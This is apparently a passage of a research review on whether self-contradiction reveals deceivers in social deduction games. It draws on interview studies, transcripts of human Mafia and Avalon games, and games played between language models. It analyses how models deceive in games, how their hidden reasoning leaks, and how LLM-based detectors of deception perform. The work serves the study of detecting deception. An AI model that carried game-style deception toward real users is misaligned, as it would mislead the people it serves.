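| Experiment and sign | Liars flagged | Truth-tellers flagged | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and colleagues, few repetitions, same open question twice | 68% | 52% | 1.3 | 40% |
| Few repetitions, specific questions in the order of events | 72% | 32% | 2.3 | 53% |
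| Few repetitions, questions jumping between topics | 84% | 28% | 3.0 | 60% |
| Masip and colleagues, few matching answers | 67% | 29% | 2.3 | 54% |
| Many evasive answers | 87% | 13% | 6.7 | 77% |
| Both signs combined | 92% | 4% | 23 | 92% |

Each row is based on only 24 or 25 liars and as many truth-tellers. The 4% in the last row is one truth-teller wrongly flagged as a liar, and a second such error would have halved the ratio to about 11. Deeb and colleagues also seem to have set their cut-offs using the same people they then classified, which usually makes a method look better than it is. The first row, which is the closest to a player retelling their story, is the weakest evidence.

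### Pairs and groups

Vernham and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of group deception, most of them with pairs, and found that liars usually prepare for being questioned separately. They agree on a simple story and keep their answers vague, while truthful groups rely on memory and try to tell everything. Members of a lying group are therefore often as consistent with each other as members of a truthful group.

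Honest partners can look less consistent than liars about small details. *Come lie with me* (Sakrisvold, 2022) compared honest and deceptive pairs, each made up of a suspect and an alibi witness. All the pairs agreed less about details that were easy to overlook, but agreement fell considerably more in the honest pairs. Honest people may have noticed different things, whereas liars who share a script have less to disagree about.

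In Werewolf, the werewolves can plan together if the rules let them talk at night. If Ana and Ben are honest and vouch for each other in Among Us but disagree about who entered the room first, the disagreement should hardly count against them. Naming different rooms would be more serious.

### The average across studies

The preprint *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* reports a separate meta-analysis for each of the four kinds of consistency. Together they cover 257 effect sizes from 52 studies, with about 4,370 participants. Within a single statement, liars were more inconsistent than truth-tellers by g = 0.22 (g is nearly the same measure as d). According to the preprint, this effect is small and fragile, and is mainly due to rare contradictions. Its Bayes factor is 1.90, so the data are only about twice as likely if there is a difference as if there is none. For changes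 between statements, the results strongly supported no difference between liars and truth-tellers.

These averages agree with *Veracity is in the eye of the beholder* (Hudson, Vrij and colleagues, 2020), which summarises earlier research as showing that liars and truth-tellers differ little in consistency across repeated statements, and that when they do differ, liars are more often the consistent ones. The experiments in the table are therefore among the more favourable ones for an auditor. Conflicts between a statement and the evidence can distinguish liars from truth-tellers better than contradictions between statements, at least when an interviewer withholds the evidence at first.

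Bogaard and colleagues nevertheless class inconsistency as a valid sign of lying. They relied on older reviews and accepted a cue if it pointed in the expected direction in more than 65% of studies or had an effect of at least 0.5. An effect of 0.22 is well below that 0.5 threshold. The four meta-analyses are probably the better guide here because they deal specifically with consistency and separate its types.

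How much an effect of 0.22 helps an auditor depends on how the inconsistencies are spread among people. Suppose inconsistency scores follow a bell curve among both liars and truth-tellers, and the auditor flags everyone above the midpoint between the two averages. The auditor would flag 54% of liars and 46% of truth-tellers. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.2, so a flag would raise the estimated probability that someone is lying from 33% to 37%.

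Rare contradictions don't follow a bell curve, though. In an invented example where 11% of liars and 5% of truth-tellers contradicted themselves, once each, the effect size would also be 0.22. But a contradiction would have a likelihood ratio of 2.2, enough to raise suspicion from 33% to 52%, while the absence of one would lower it only to 32%. The example fits the finding that a few contradictions produce most of the effect. A clear contradiction might then be worth following up, although an auditor that waited for one would miss 89% of the liars.

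### How honest accounts change

If an auditor counts every change in a story equally, most of what it counts will be accurate memories. In Gilbert and Fisher's experiment, described in the first section, dropped and added details were nearly as accurate as repeated ones. Such changes are also common. *That's not what you said the first time* (Stanley and Benjamin, 2016) reports that the average person repeated 20.4 details, dropped 9.2 and added 8.4, and that 98% of people added at least two.

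Combining these counts with the accuracy rates gives an estimate of how much a change reveals about accuracy:

| | Details per person | Accurate | Wrong details per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given both times | 20.4 | 95% | 1.0 |
| Dropped | 9.2 | 93% | 0.6 |
| Added | 8.4 | 87% | 1.1 |

An auditor that marked every dropped or added detail would make about 18 marks per person, with fewer than two on wrong details. It would also miss one wrong detail that the person repeated. About 63% of the wrong details changed, compared with 45% of the right ones, so changes were only 1.4 times as common among wrong details. The wrong details were mistakes by witnesses trying to be accurate, so this ratio is not evidence about lying.

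Contradictory details were rare but much less accurate (49%). If an auditor gives each change one point, a single contradiction is hard to notice among 18 points for harmless changes. It makes more sense to count contradictions separately and treat additions and omissions as reasons to ask a question.

What people remember changes between attempts even when they aren't telling a story. Stanley and Benjamin showed students 60 simple drawings and had them list as many as they could remember, then do it again after a three-minute computer game. The two lists differed a good deal. Items on only one list were less accurate than items on both, but items added to the second list were as accurate as items dropped from the first. Lawyers' suspicion of details that a witness mentions late therefore seems unfair.

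Stanley and Benjamin also found that people whose lists changed more were less accurate overall, even on the items they remembered every time. They had expected this because some people are more willing than others to report memories they are unsure of, and such memories are less accurate and less stable. If this carries over to games, a player who keeps changing small details may be a poor witness, whichever side they are on. An auditor could then give less weight to that player's reports about others without becoming more suspicious of the player.

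### Do judges improve when they look for inconsistencies?

People judging an account often disagree about whether it is consistent. Hudson and colleagues (2020) describe an experiment by Granhag and Strömwall in which 125 people watched three interviews with the same suspect. Consistency was the most common reason they gave for their verdict. Of the 78 people who mentioned it, 38 said the statements were consistent and 40 said they were inconsistent.

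Hudson and colleagues then tested the heuristic directly. They interviewed people twice, a week apart, about a real or invented happy event, such as spending Christmas on a beach. Another 285 people each read four of the 16 pairs of transcripts. Readers were more likely to believe pairs that seemed more consistent, but they were right only 50.9% of the time. They recognised 66% of the true accounts, which implies they caught about 36% of the false ones.

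The readers' counts of contradictions, omissions and repetitions didn't match those of trained coders either. The coders' counts didn't differ significantly between true and false accounts, so counting as accurately as the coders wouldn't have helped the readers. Oddly, the readers' overall impression of consistency did predict which accounts were true. The study used only 16 pairs of transcripts, so this finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

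Masip and colleagues had more success using transcripts from their own experiment. They recruited 475 students and 142 police officers, and gave each student 12 suspects to judge, half of them guilty. Judges saw the two interviews side by side. Some had to count matching answers, some evasive answers, and others a combination of the two. Accuracy ranged from 60% to over 90%. Judges were more accurate when they counted evasive answers than when they counted matching ones, and most accurate when they combined the two. Police officers showed the same pattern as students.

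However, the instruction to look for inconsistencies probably did not help. Judges without instructions were right about 75% of the time, apparently because they already paid attention to consistency and evasion. The statistical rule based on consistency alone was right only 69% of the time on the same interviews, so even a judge who followed the consistency instruction perfectly could hardly have beaten them. The improvement came from also considering evasive answers.

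Access to both interviews may have mattered more. The interviewers were right only 54% of the time. Each had questioned a given suspect only once, so they couldn't compare the suspect's answers across interviews. Readers with both transcripts could, although they also didn't have to run an interview. This partly supports keeping a claim log, but only for interviews whose questions Masip and colleagues had designed to make liars slip up.

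Knowing which signs are supposed to be valid doesn't seem to help people catch lies. In the study by Bogaard and colleagues, people with more correct beliefs about verbal cues rated true statements as slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14), but they were no better at rating false statements (0.01).

Sakrisvold wrote short case descriptions in which two people's statements agreed, contradicted each other, or had little in common. Contradictions made readers less inclined to believe the statements, but a lack of overlap did not. This distinction is sensible because honest accounts often differ, but an auditor could easily lose it by adding all inconsistencies into one score.

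### What differs in a game

The liars in these experiments mostly described something they had not experienced, such as a film they had only read about. Haneen Deeb's thesis, *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, finds that familiarity with an event helps both liars and truth-tellers stay consistent. A werewolf sees the same votes and deaths as everyone else, so they can describe most of the game truthfully. They only have to invent a role, perhaps some night actions, and reasons for suspecting people. An impostor in Among Us who lies about where they were is closer to a suspect with a false alibi.

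Players also have less to remember. "I'm a villager" is one detail that anyone can repeat. A false Seer needs a list of inspections, but after two nights the list has only two names. This leaves few details to compare with measures such as the share of repeated details, which produced the large effects in Deeb and colleagues' experiment.

Most games last minutes or hours, so players have little time to forget a story they invented. Masip and colleagues waited a week partly because they expected forgetting to expose liars. But deceivers in a game often have to answer an accusation on the spot, with less preparation than most liars in experiments had. Interview studies can't settle whether this makes them contradict themselves more often.

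A written log prevents arguments about what somebody said, and an auditor who uses it avoids the memory errors that listeners make. If the players can also read the log, as in text-based games, both werewolves and honest players can check their earlier claims before making new ones, so both should contradict themselves less.

The biggest difference is that truth-tellers in the experiments had nothing to hide. In the compact version of Werewolf with six players on the village's side, the Seer might always pose as a villager before revealing their role, and so always contradict themselves. If 5% of the other five good players also contradict themselves, the share for all six is (5 × 5% + 100%)/6, or 21%. If 11% of werewolves contradict themselves, the likelihood ratio is about 0.5. A contradiction would then be evidence that a player is good, unless the auditor treats changes in claimed role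 separately from other contradictions.

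## What do transcripts of human games show about finding deceivers from their history?

In transcripts of human games, programs that analyze what players wrote can pick out deceivers somewhat better than chance. Researchers can check each guess because they know every player's role in hundreds of recorded games. It is still unclear whether contradictions contribute to this result, because the main studies score the text as a whole and don't count how often each side contradicts itself.

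### From word counts to language models

The largest collection comes from Mafiascum, an internet forum where one day of the game usually lasts two weeks. In *The Mafiascum Dataset*, de Ruiter and Kachergis (2018) collected 685 games and merged everything a player wrote in one game into a single document, which gave them 9,676 documents averaging almost 4,000 words. They labelled each document by its writer's role and fitted a simple statistical model to features such as the share of negations, angry words and pronouns, and an average of numerical codes that stand for the words.

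The model rates a random mafioso's document as more suspicious than a random townsperson's 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For documents of at least 5,000 words, the figure is 68%. The paper's main measure, average precision, was 0.29, compared with 0.23 for guessing. For the long documents, it was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for guessing. Interview studies found an effect size of 0.22 for inconsistency within a statement, which would correspond to about 56% on the same pairwise comparison if the scores followed bell curves.

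This model couldn't have detected a contradiction, though, because it averages over words. Its score would be the same whether a player said "I trust Dan" before or after "I never trusted Dan".

For *Putting the Con in Context*, Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022) collected much shorter games by paying people to play Mafia in a chat room, with two and a half minutes of discussion per in-game day. They kept 44 games with 421 players, who sent about five messages each on average. The researchers then trained two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, to recognise mafiosi from their messages. The GPT-2 version estimates how likely each of a player's messages would be from a mafioso and from a bystander, given the conversation so far, and combines these estimates over the whole game.

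The test set was five games, in which 39 players spoke, 10 of them mafiosi. The two best models classified 74% of the players correctly, compared with 62% for random guessing. But calling everybody a bystander would also score 74%, because 29 of the 39 were bystanders. The models had to name exactly ten mafiosi, and their other scores imply that they got five right, compared with two or three for random guessing. The models had probably learned something, but ten mafiosi are too few to say how much.

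They may have learned, in part, that mafiosi talk more. In five games that Ibraheem and colleagues examined by hand, the average mafioso mentioned other players 2.00 times and the average bystander 1.06 times. But across the whole collection, mafiosi sent 8.9 messages each and bystanders 4.2, so the two sides probably mentioned others about equally often per message. Mafiosi probably sent more messages partly because they don't get killed at night and so have more days on which to speak. The researchers didn't count contradictions.

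The Avalon games that Stepputtis and colleagues published in 2023 are better suited to a consistency auditor because everyone plays to the end. Thirty people played 20 six-player games, which averaged 119 messages each, compared with 49 for the Mafia games. The researchers asked language models to work out the roles from the chat, the public record or both, and the models did worse than people. In later tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini did worse than chance on the same chats. Stepputtis and colleagues did not measure how often players contradicted themselves.

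In *Finding deceivers in social context with large language models* (2024), Yoo and Kim tested GPT-4 on 15 of the Mafia games. They cut each transcript off after successive days' votes, which gave 31 partial transcripts, and asked GPT-4 to name the two mafiosi in each. It got at least one right in 25 of the 31 (81%) and both right in 6 (19%). They report 33% and 2% for random guessing, but their random guesses were always among 12 players, and the average game had about ten. With ten players, the chance of getting at least one right is 38%.

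When GPT-4 had to name a single suspect, it was right 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the actual bystanders' votes. Its accuracy rose from 5 out of 15 after the second day to 3 out of 4 after the fourth, while the bystanders' accuracy fell. Yoo and Kim suggest that GPT-4 made better use of the longer history, but guessing was also easier by then because fewer players were still alive. The bystanders' decline may be a selection effect, because games in which people vote well end early.

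They then removed the votes from the transcripts, and GPT-4 named at least one mafioso in 20 of 31 cases instead of 25. Given only the votes, it did so in only 7, which is worse than guessing. So the conversation mattered more than the votes, at least for GPT-4. But votes can help in several ways, such as by showing who votes with whom, and the test doesn't separate these from conflicts between what players say and how they vote. In one explanation printed in the paper, GPT-4 suspected two players because they had voted for the same person on the first day and for different people on the second, although neither had contradicted anything they said.

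### Labels for roles and labels for lies

The Mafia collections label a document "deceptive" if its writer belonged to the Mafia, whether or not the document contains a lie. This label is sensible for finding mafiosi but causes problems when researchers use it to find lies. *UNIDECOR* (2023) combines the Mafiascum documents with other collections on deception, including one of 1,492 reviews, some truthful and the rest fake or deceptive. The review labels describe the text itself rather than who wrote it.

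Annotators marked about 429 of the 2,384 messages in the Avalon data as deceptive, all of them sent by evil players. If evil players talked as much as the others, they sent about 795 messages, and labelling every message from an evil player as deceptive would be wrong about 46% of the time.

A model trained on role labels may learn any difference between the two sides, including how much they talk. Clay and colleagues follow the example of *UNIDECOR* in their role labels, but point out that *UNIDECOR* doesn't keep the Mafiascum messages in order, so readers can't tell whether a player's story changed.

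The Avalon labels have the opposite problem, because they leave out good players' lies. An auditor that caught Merlin lying about what they know would be marked wrong.

### Does the earlier conversation help?

Clay and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a message's history helps to identify deception. They had the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash label each of the 2,384 Avalon messages as true or deceptive, once from the message alone and once with everything that all players had written earlier in the game. With the history, its accuracy rose from 37.8% to 69.5%, which they present as evidence that history is valuable.

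However, 82% of the messages were labelled true, so always answering "true" would have scored higher. On balanced accuracy, Gemini only went from 52.0% to 52.5%. Together, the two scores show what changed. If T is the share of true messages that Gemini labelled correctly and D the share of deceptive messages that it caught, then

accuracy = 0.82 × T + 0.18 × D

balanced accuracy = (T + D) / 2

Solving these equations for T and D gives the last four rows of the table.

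| | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.8% | 69.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 52.0% | 52.5% |
| True messages labelled correctly | 30% | 79% |
| Deceptive messages caught | 74% | 26% |
| All messages labelled deceptive | 71% | 22% |
| Accuracy of random labels with the same share of "deceptive" | 36.6% | 68.0% |

Gemini labeled most messages deceptive without the history and most of them true with it. Its accuracy rose because most of the messages were true. If the labels had been assigned at random in the same proportions, accuracy would still have risen by 31 percentage points, almost exactly as much as it did. Gemini also detected far fewer of the deceptive messages when it had the history.

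With the history, the likelihood ratio of a "deceptive" label rose from 1.06 to 1.24. Such a label raises the probability that a message is deceptive from 18% to 19% without the history, and to 21% with it. This small improvement may be due to chance, because the margin of error on the balanced accuracy is about 2.3 percentage points if the messages are independent, and larger if messages from the same game resemble each other.

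The other models support the suspicion that the labels depended heavily on how the researchers presented the text. After training and testing with Gemini's instructions around each message, ModernBERT switched from labelling every message true to labelling every message deceptive. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 18%, while its balanced accuracy stayed at 50%. (Two figures for the other classifiers can't be right. A classifier that is correct on 81.5% of these messages can't have a balanced accuracy of 46.7%, for example. Gemini's figures are consistent with each other.)

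Clay and colleagues also tested five versions of the instructions on a sample with equal numbers of true and deceptive messages. Balanced accuracy ranged from 51% to 55%. With 480 messages, the margin of error is about 4.5 points, so there is little evidence that any version works better than another. Some versions included an example of a deceptive message, which Gemini had composed from all the deceptive messages in the test data. Even with this hint about the answers, accuracy was still close to chance.

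In that example, a player says they are good, will approve the proposed team and aren't sure about anyone yet. An honest player could write the same thing. If an evil player repeats it every round, an auditor will find no contradiction in the earlier messages. This may be one reason the history helped so little.

The experiment shows that adding a transcript to a model's input isn't enough to make it a useful auditor, but it doesn't show that history is useless for finding deceivers. Gemini had to judge single messages, whereas an auditor judges players and can combine evidence from the whole game. The instructions told Gemini to use the history, but not to compare the speaker's earlier claims with the new one. Clay and colleagues themselves suggest that asking a model to consider the speaker's past behaviour might work better. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also an old model by now.

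### Training a detector on generated games

Human transcripts are scarce, so *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated 250 games of a simplified Avalon with five players, two of them evil, and no special roles. A program first fixed the roles, mission results, teams and votes. Language models then wrote what four players said after each mission. The fifth, a good player called the Investigator, had to work out which two were evil. The games contain 5,000 utterances, 1,000 of them by the Investigator.

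The writing instructions gave each of the four speakers one of three skill levels and a tactic from a list of 37, such as sharing evidence or cherry-picking. The instructions describe a low-skilled evil player as a clumsy deceiver prone to obvious signs such as self-contradiction. Low-skilled good players may sound confused or emotional, but their description doesn't include self-contradiction. If a detector learns from these games that contradictions point to evil players, it has learned a pattern the language models were instructed to write, so its success on such games can't show that real deceivers contradict themselves.

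The tactics have the same problem on a larger scale. Some are reserved for good players and others for evil players, and 86% of the 4,000 utterances use one of these restricted tactics, so recognising the tactic is usually enough to identify the role. Only 43 of the good players' roughly 2,000 utterances use the tactics that represent an honest mistake or a sincere false belief, so an auditor would raise fewer false alarms than it might with real people.

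For each round, GPT-5.4 wrote two analyses from the Investigator's point of view without knowing the roles, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better one as the reference. In the last round, the chosen analysis named both evil players in 233 of the 250 games (93.2%), compared with the 16.7% expected from picking two of the four other players at random. The share of analyses that named both rose from 38% after the first mission to 97% after the fifth, which suggests that evidence accumulates over the game.

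A fairer comparison would also use the failed missions, which rule out some pairs. Guessing among the remaining pairs would solve about 81 games, or 32%. Saad and colleagues attribute the rest of the success to the dialogue. This is probably mostly right, but the program also used the roles when it chose the teams and votes, so these may also help identify the evil players. Testing the task without dialogue would show how much the teams and votes contribute.

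The judge that chose between the two analyses also knew the true roles. When both analyses met all the criteria, which happened in 79% of cases, it was supposed to prefer the one closer to the truth. If each analysis had been right 74% of the time, independently of the other, picking a correct one whenever possible would be enough to reach 93%. The real distortion seems much smaller, because two people who didn't know the roles agreed with the judge in 96 and 97 of 100 cases.

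Saad and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on 225 of the games. It first learned to imitate the reference analyses and then improved by trial and error, with rewards that included naming the right players. The best version solved 18 of the other 25 games, while the untrained Qwen solved 6 or 12, depending on the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 also solved 18 without this training, GPT-5.6 Sol 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12. The best version of Qwen had also learned to name each speaker's tactic, which in these games is close to learning the role.

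The 20 human Avalon games are a better test of whether any of this applies to people. In these games the Investigator judges five other players, so a random guess finds both evil players in 1 game out of 10. The table compares the untrained model with two trained versions. Its middle columns are calculated from the recall and the number of players named per round, which the paper reports for all 82 rounds.

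| Detector on human games | Evil players named | Good players named | Balanced accuracy | Games solved at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for an analysis | 37% | 15% | 61% | 8 of 20 |
| Trained, asked for an analysis (average of three runs) | 62% | 30% | 66% | 8 of 20 |
| Untrained, also asked for tactics | 38% | 26% | 56% | 4 of 20 |
| Trained, also asked for tactics | 64% | 38% | 63% | 7 of 20 |

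Training made the model correctly name more evil players, but also wrongly name more good ones. The balanced accuracy suggests a modest real improvement. In the version without tactics, the number of games solved didn't change. Across the training methods, the detectors solved between 20% and 47% of the human games on average, compared with 20% and 40% for the untrained model.

The paper emphasises instead that, over all rounds, every trained detector beat the untrained model on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The untrained model scored 0.43 to 0.46 and the trained ones 0.53 to 0.60. But naming all five players in every round would score 0.57 in these games, because naming many suspects raises F1 when evil players are common. Most of the improvement could therefore come from naming more players, much as Gemini's accuracy rose because it labelled more messages true.

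The instructions mattered about as much as the training. When Saad and colleagues added advice on how to weigh the evidence and told the model how many players to name, the untrained model solved an average of 6 human games instead of 3. They didn't compare detectors that used contradictions with detectors that didn't on either set of games, so even a clear success on the human games wouldn't have shown whether contradictions were the reason.

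### The missing test

Answering the question requires comparing the same detector with and without information about contradictions, and none of these studies did that. Yoo and Kim come closest with their transcripts with and without votes, but a player's votes reveal much more than whether they match the player's words.

The first version would use the public record, how much each player said, how long they survived, and general features of their language, but not contradictions. The second would add the number of contradictions of each type, counting changes of claimed role separately because players on the good team with special roles have reason to make them. If the second version did better on games not used to build either version, contradictions would contain information that the other evidence lacks.

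Contradictions are harder to leave out when the detector is a language model that reads the whole transcript, because it can detect them itself. Researchers could instead make two copies of the transcript, deleting the earlier of two conflicting claims from one and an equally long, harmless remark by the same player from the other. If deleting the claim lowered the model's estimate that the player was a deceiver by more than deleting the remark did, the model had probably been using the contradiction. Nie and colleagues similarly deleted earlier lines to check what their classifiers had learned.

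The comparison also has to account for how much each player talks. Suppose each mafioso sends nine messages and each bystander four, roughly the averages in the games of Ibraheem and colleagues. Wrongly marking 1% of message pairs as contradictions would then flag about 30% of mafiosi and 6% of bystanders, a likelihood ratio of about 5 even if nobody contradicted themselves. Each deceiver should therefore be matched with honest players from the same game who said about as much over the same number of days.

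The results should be reported per player and separately for each side, because a single accuracy figure can hide the kind of shift that happened with Gemini. Good players with special roles should also be reported separately. If an auditor flags 40% of deceivers, 10% of ordinary villagers and 80% of Seers, an average over the good side would hide how much more often it wrongly flags Seers than villagers.

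Such a test needs many games, because contradictions may be rare. Suppose 11% of deceivers and 5% of honest players contradict themselves, as in the previous section's invented example. Researchers would need about 320 deceivers and as many matched honest players to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Human games | Deceivers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
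| Avalon, 20 games | 40 | too few players |
| Mafia chat room, 44 games | 87 | too few players, and few messages from each |
| Mafiascum, 685 games | about 2,200 documents | the record needs careful cleaning |

Only Mafiascum is large enough, but several features of its archive could mislead a consistency auditor. Until 2014, two people could share an account, so contradictory posts from one account might come from different people. When a player drops out, a replacement takes over their role and may disagree with what the first player said. De Ruiter and Kachergis keep the two players' messages in separate documents, and an auditor would have to do the same. They also remove what each player wrote in the 24 hours before their final post, because players who have just been voted out no longer need to keep up their story. Otherwise, an auditor would count confessions, most of them from deceivers,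 as contradictions.

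## Does the signal hold when the players are language models?

A contradiction is probably weak evidence of a deceiver among language models too, because honest models often misstate what they did and saw. The evidence for this is indirect, because researchers who study games between models mostly measure suspicion, detection and false claims, and seldom count how often each side contradicts itself.

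An honest model can contradict itself in ways that an attentive person rarely would. It may invent a fact, such as a visit to a room it never entered, or lose track of an earlier statement because the transcript has grown too long to process at once. It may also repeat another player's accusation as something it saw itself. In *QUACK*, for example, 15.1% of the crew's claims about locations and sightings were false. A deceiving model can reread the whole transcript before each message to check that a new lie fits the old ones, which people in a spoken game cannot do.

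The next table shows how both effects make a flagged contradiction weaker evidence of deception. Memory errors make honest players and deceivers contradict themselves equally often, and some deceivers also slip up in a lie. All the rates are invented, and the starting probability that a player is a deceiver is 1/3.

| Players with a memory error | Deceivers who slip up in a lie | Deceivers flagged | Honest players flagged | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion after a flag |
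|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 24% | 5% | 4.8 | 71% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 38% |
| 50% | 5% | 52% | 50% | 1.05 | 34% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 1.95 | 49% |

A better memory should reduce both kinds of error. In the last row, a flag is more informative than in the second, but the auditor now misses 90% of the deceivers.

### Whom do models suspect?

In Agarwal and colleagues' Werewolf games, the listeners also judged whether each statement was deceptive and rated how suspicious it was. The paper doesn't name the language model that played.

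| Role | Statements | Average suspicion | Observers who called a statement deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 47.9% | 49.8% |
| Werewolf | 74 | 53.3% | 60.1% |
| Seer | 61 | 55.1% | 61.8% |
| Doctor | 39 | 60.8% | 60.5% |

Suspicion of the good side averaged 51.7% across all its statements, only 1.6 points less than suspicion of the werewolves. Observers called the werewolves' statements deceptive 60.1% of the time and the good side's 54.4% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. For a villager facing two werewolves among seven other players, one such verdict would raise the probability that the speaker is a werewolf from 29% to 31%. The werewolves won 70 of the 100 games and the village won 10.

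However, the paper's figures conflict on more than the werewolves' rate of deception. The abstract reports 7,320 statements, but the body reports 324, of which the speakers labelled 69.4% deceptive. The body also gives an average of 32.4 statements per game, which would produce 324 statements in 10 games and 3,240 in 100. The Doctor's average suspicion is 60.8% in the figures by role but 44–46% in the account of how suspicion changed over the rounds.

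The abstract claims that suspicion of werewolves rises from 52% to over 60% while suspicion of villagers stays flat, which is its most encouraging claim for an auditor. This is hard to reconcile with the ratings at the end of the games, when villagers suspected the werewolves (46.0%) less than they suspected the Doctor (51.7%) or the Seer (53.7%).

The protocol is still worth copying, because it records the speaker's own label alongside the listeners' verdicts. The verdict counts, at least, add up. Listeners flagged 57% of the statements that speakers had labelled deceptive and 44% of those labelled honest, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. About 72% of the judged statements were deceptive, so the 71–73% precision reported in the abstract is about what listeners would get by calling every statement deceptive.

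Agarwal and colleagues report that listeners flagged fabrications 40.1% of the time, omissions 57.5% and honest statements 51.4%. These figures contradict their claim that listeners catch fabrications more reliably than omissions because fabrications conflict with information already revealed. A consistency auditor depends on such conflicts. With only 28 fabrications, the result may not mean much, but it doesn't support the idea that invented facts give a model away.

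### Are models harder to catch than people?

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, used the same detector on Mafia games between models and between people. They ran 35 games, each with ten GPT-4o players, two of them mafiosi, using the rules of the human chat-room games that Ibraheem and colleagues collected. They kept the 28 human games in which everybody played properly. They hid the roles of eliminated players and, following Yoo and Kim's method, had GPT-4 Turbo name the two mafiosi after successive days. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo named at least one correctly.

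| Transcript up to | Games between models | Games between people |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (62%) |
| All | 58 of 111 (52%) | 51 of 87 (59%) |
| Random guess | 38% | 40% |

The detector named both mafiosi in 8% of the model transcripts and 13% of the human ones, compared with 2–3% for guessing.

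Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive better than people, but the data support this only weakly. The overall gap is 6 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. That margin treats every partial transcript as independent evidence, but many come from the same game, so the true margin is probably larger. The gap is also widest on the first day and reverses on the fourth.

The models' transcripts are also much longer, at about 29,500 words per game compared with 430 for people. Kao and colleagues doubt that the length overwhelmed the detector, because it did better as the games went on. But guessing also gets easier as a game goes on, as it did in Yoo and Kim's test. By the fourth day, three of the ten players have died at night and are obviously innocent, and a random guess among the other seven includes at least one mafioso 52% of the time.

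Even a real difference wouldn't prove that the model mafiosi lied well, because the detector would also do worse if the honest models looked more suspicious, as the Seer and the Doctor did in Agarwal and colleagues' figures by role. It is also unclear whether contradictions played any part. The two detector explanations printed in the paper refer to voting patterns, attempts to deflect suspicion and changes in how much a player took part. They mention inconsistencies only once, as something the night's victim had been pointing out.

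### Revealing a role by accident

Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that models are poor at sustaining deception. The game is Secret Hitler. In the five-player version, three liberals face two players on the fascist side, one of whom has the role of Hitler. Each round, the players elect a President and a Chancellor. The President secretly draws three policy cards, discards one and passes two to the Chancellor, who enacts one. If the two later disagree about which cards changed hands, at least one of them is lying or mistaken. The fascist side wins if six fascist policies are enacted, or if Hitler is elected Chancellor after three have been enacted.

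Five open-weight models each played at least 100 games against four opponents that followed simple scripts, with chat messages written by a language model. After each round, Llama 3.3 70B read a fascist-side player's messages and actions and guessed that player's role. Bauer counted the deception as successful if the guess was "liberal" or "unknown". Deception succeeded less often as the games went on, but some decline was inevitable because the judge often answered "unknown" at the start and had more evidence each round.

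The models trained to reason step by step were the worst at hiding their roles. Bauer attributes this partly to private reasoning accidentally appearing in the public chat, especially with Qwen 3 32B. In some cases, the reasoning exceeded its length limit, so the software could not detect where it ended. Bauer describes these leaks as occasional in one place and frequent in another. An auditor can spot a player that reveals its fascist strategy this way without a log of its claims, and better software would prevent such leaks.

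The models failed at some hidden roles but did well as Hitler, winning 80% to 97% of their games. Experienced people won 55%, although they faced other people. Bauer explains that Hitler mostly has to seem agreeable enough to become Chancellor. A player who does that says little that could later prove inconsistent. Milkowski and Weninger similarly found that deceptive players in Among Us became more evasive under pressure, although this rarely helped them win.

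The larger models most often tried to persuade other players by appealing to consistency, reminding them of their earlier votes, claims or principles, while people used a wider range of appeals. This finding is tentative because the language model that sorted the messages agreed poorly with human labels, scoring 0.10 out of 1.

### How much of the inconsistency is memory?

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) shows that the players' memory and instructions strongly affect what they say. The thesis covers more than 8,700 text-based games of Among Us with 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In an existing version of the game, players regularly mentioned rooms they had never visited and repeated hearsay as if they had seen it themselves. Impostors sometimes confessed to a killing.

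Mirakhor therefore replaced the players' free-form notes with a structured ledger. On each turn, a player fills in fixed fields, such as where it has been and whom it has seen, and the game software stores them. A filter checks each message against the true record before the other players see it. If a player describes something it couldn't have seen, or an impostor gives away the killing, the model has to rewrite the message.

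| Version | Rate of hallucinations |
|---|---|
| No memory | 59.8% |
| Free-form notes | 64.5% |
| Full system without the filter (crewmates) | 26.3% |
| Full system with ledger and filter | 7.8% |

The comparison is rough, because the third figure comes from a separate test and the thesis gives the rates per meeting in one place and per utterance in another. Still, the players' goals were the same in every version, so the drop reflects better record-keeping, not greater honesty. Free-form notes did no better than no memory, perhaps because a model that writes down a false memory later treats it as fact.

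Bauer's results also suggest that a model's own notes help it little. Giving Llama 3.3 70B a record of its earlier reflections and choices raised its win rate by 0.7 points, well within chance, and its accuracy at identifying roles fell from 43.1% to 38.8%. *Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information*, the source of the game with the "possessed" player, tries to make an agent more consistent by giving it summaries of the dialogue and a fixed character. If a summary can prevent contradictions without changing the agent's role, then an auditor who counts contradictions is partly measuring memory. But a summary can also cause a contradiction by omitting or distorting a claim, which is a reason to store verified facts separately.

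In a game between language models, an auditor should know what each player can remember, because otherwise it may flag the player with the worst memory rather than one that is lying.

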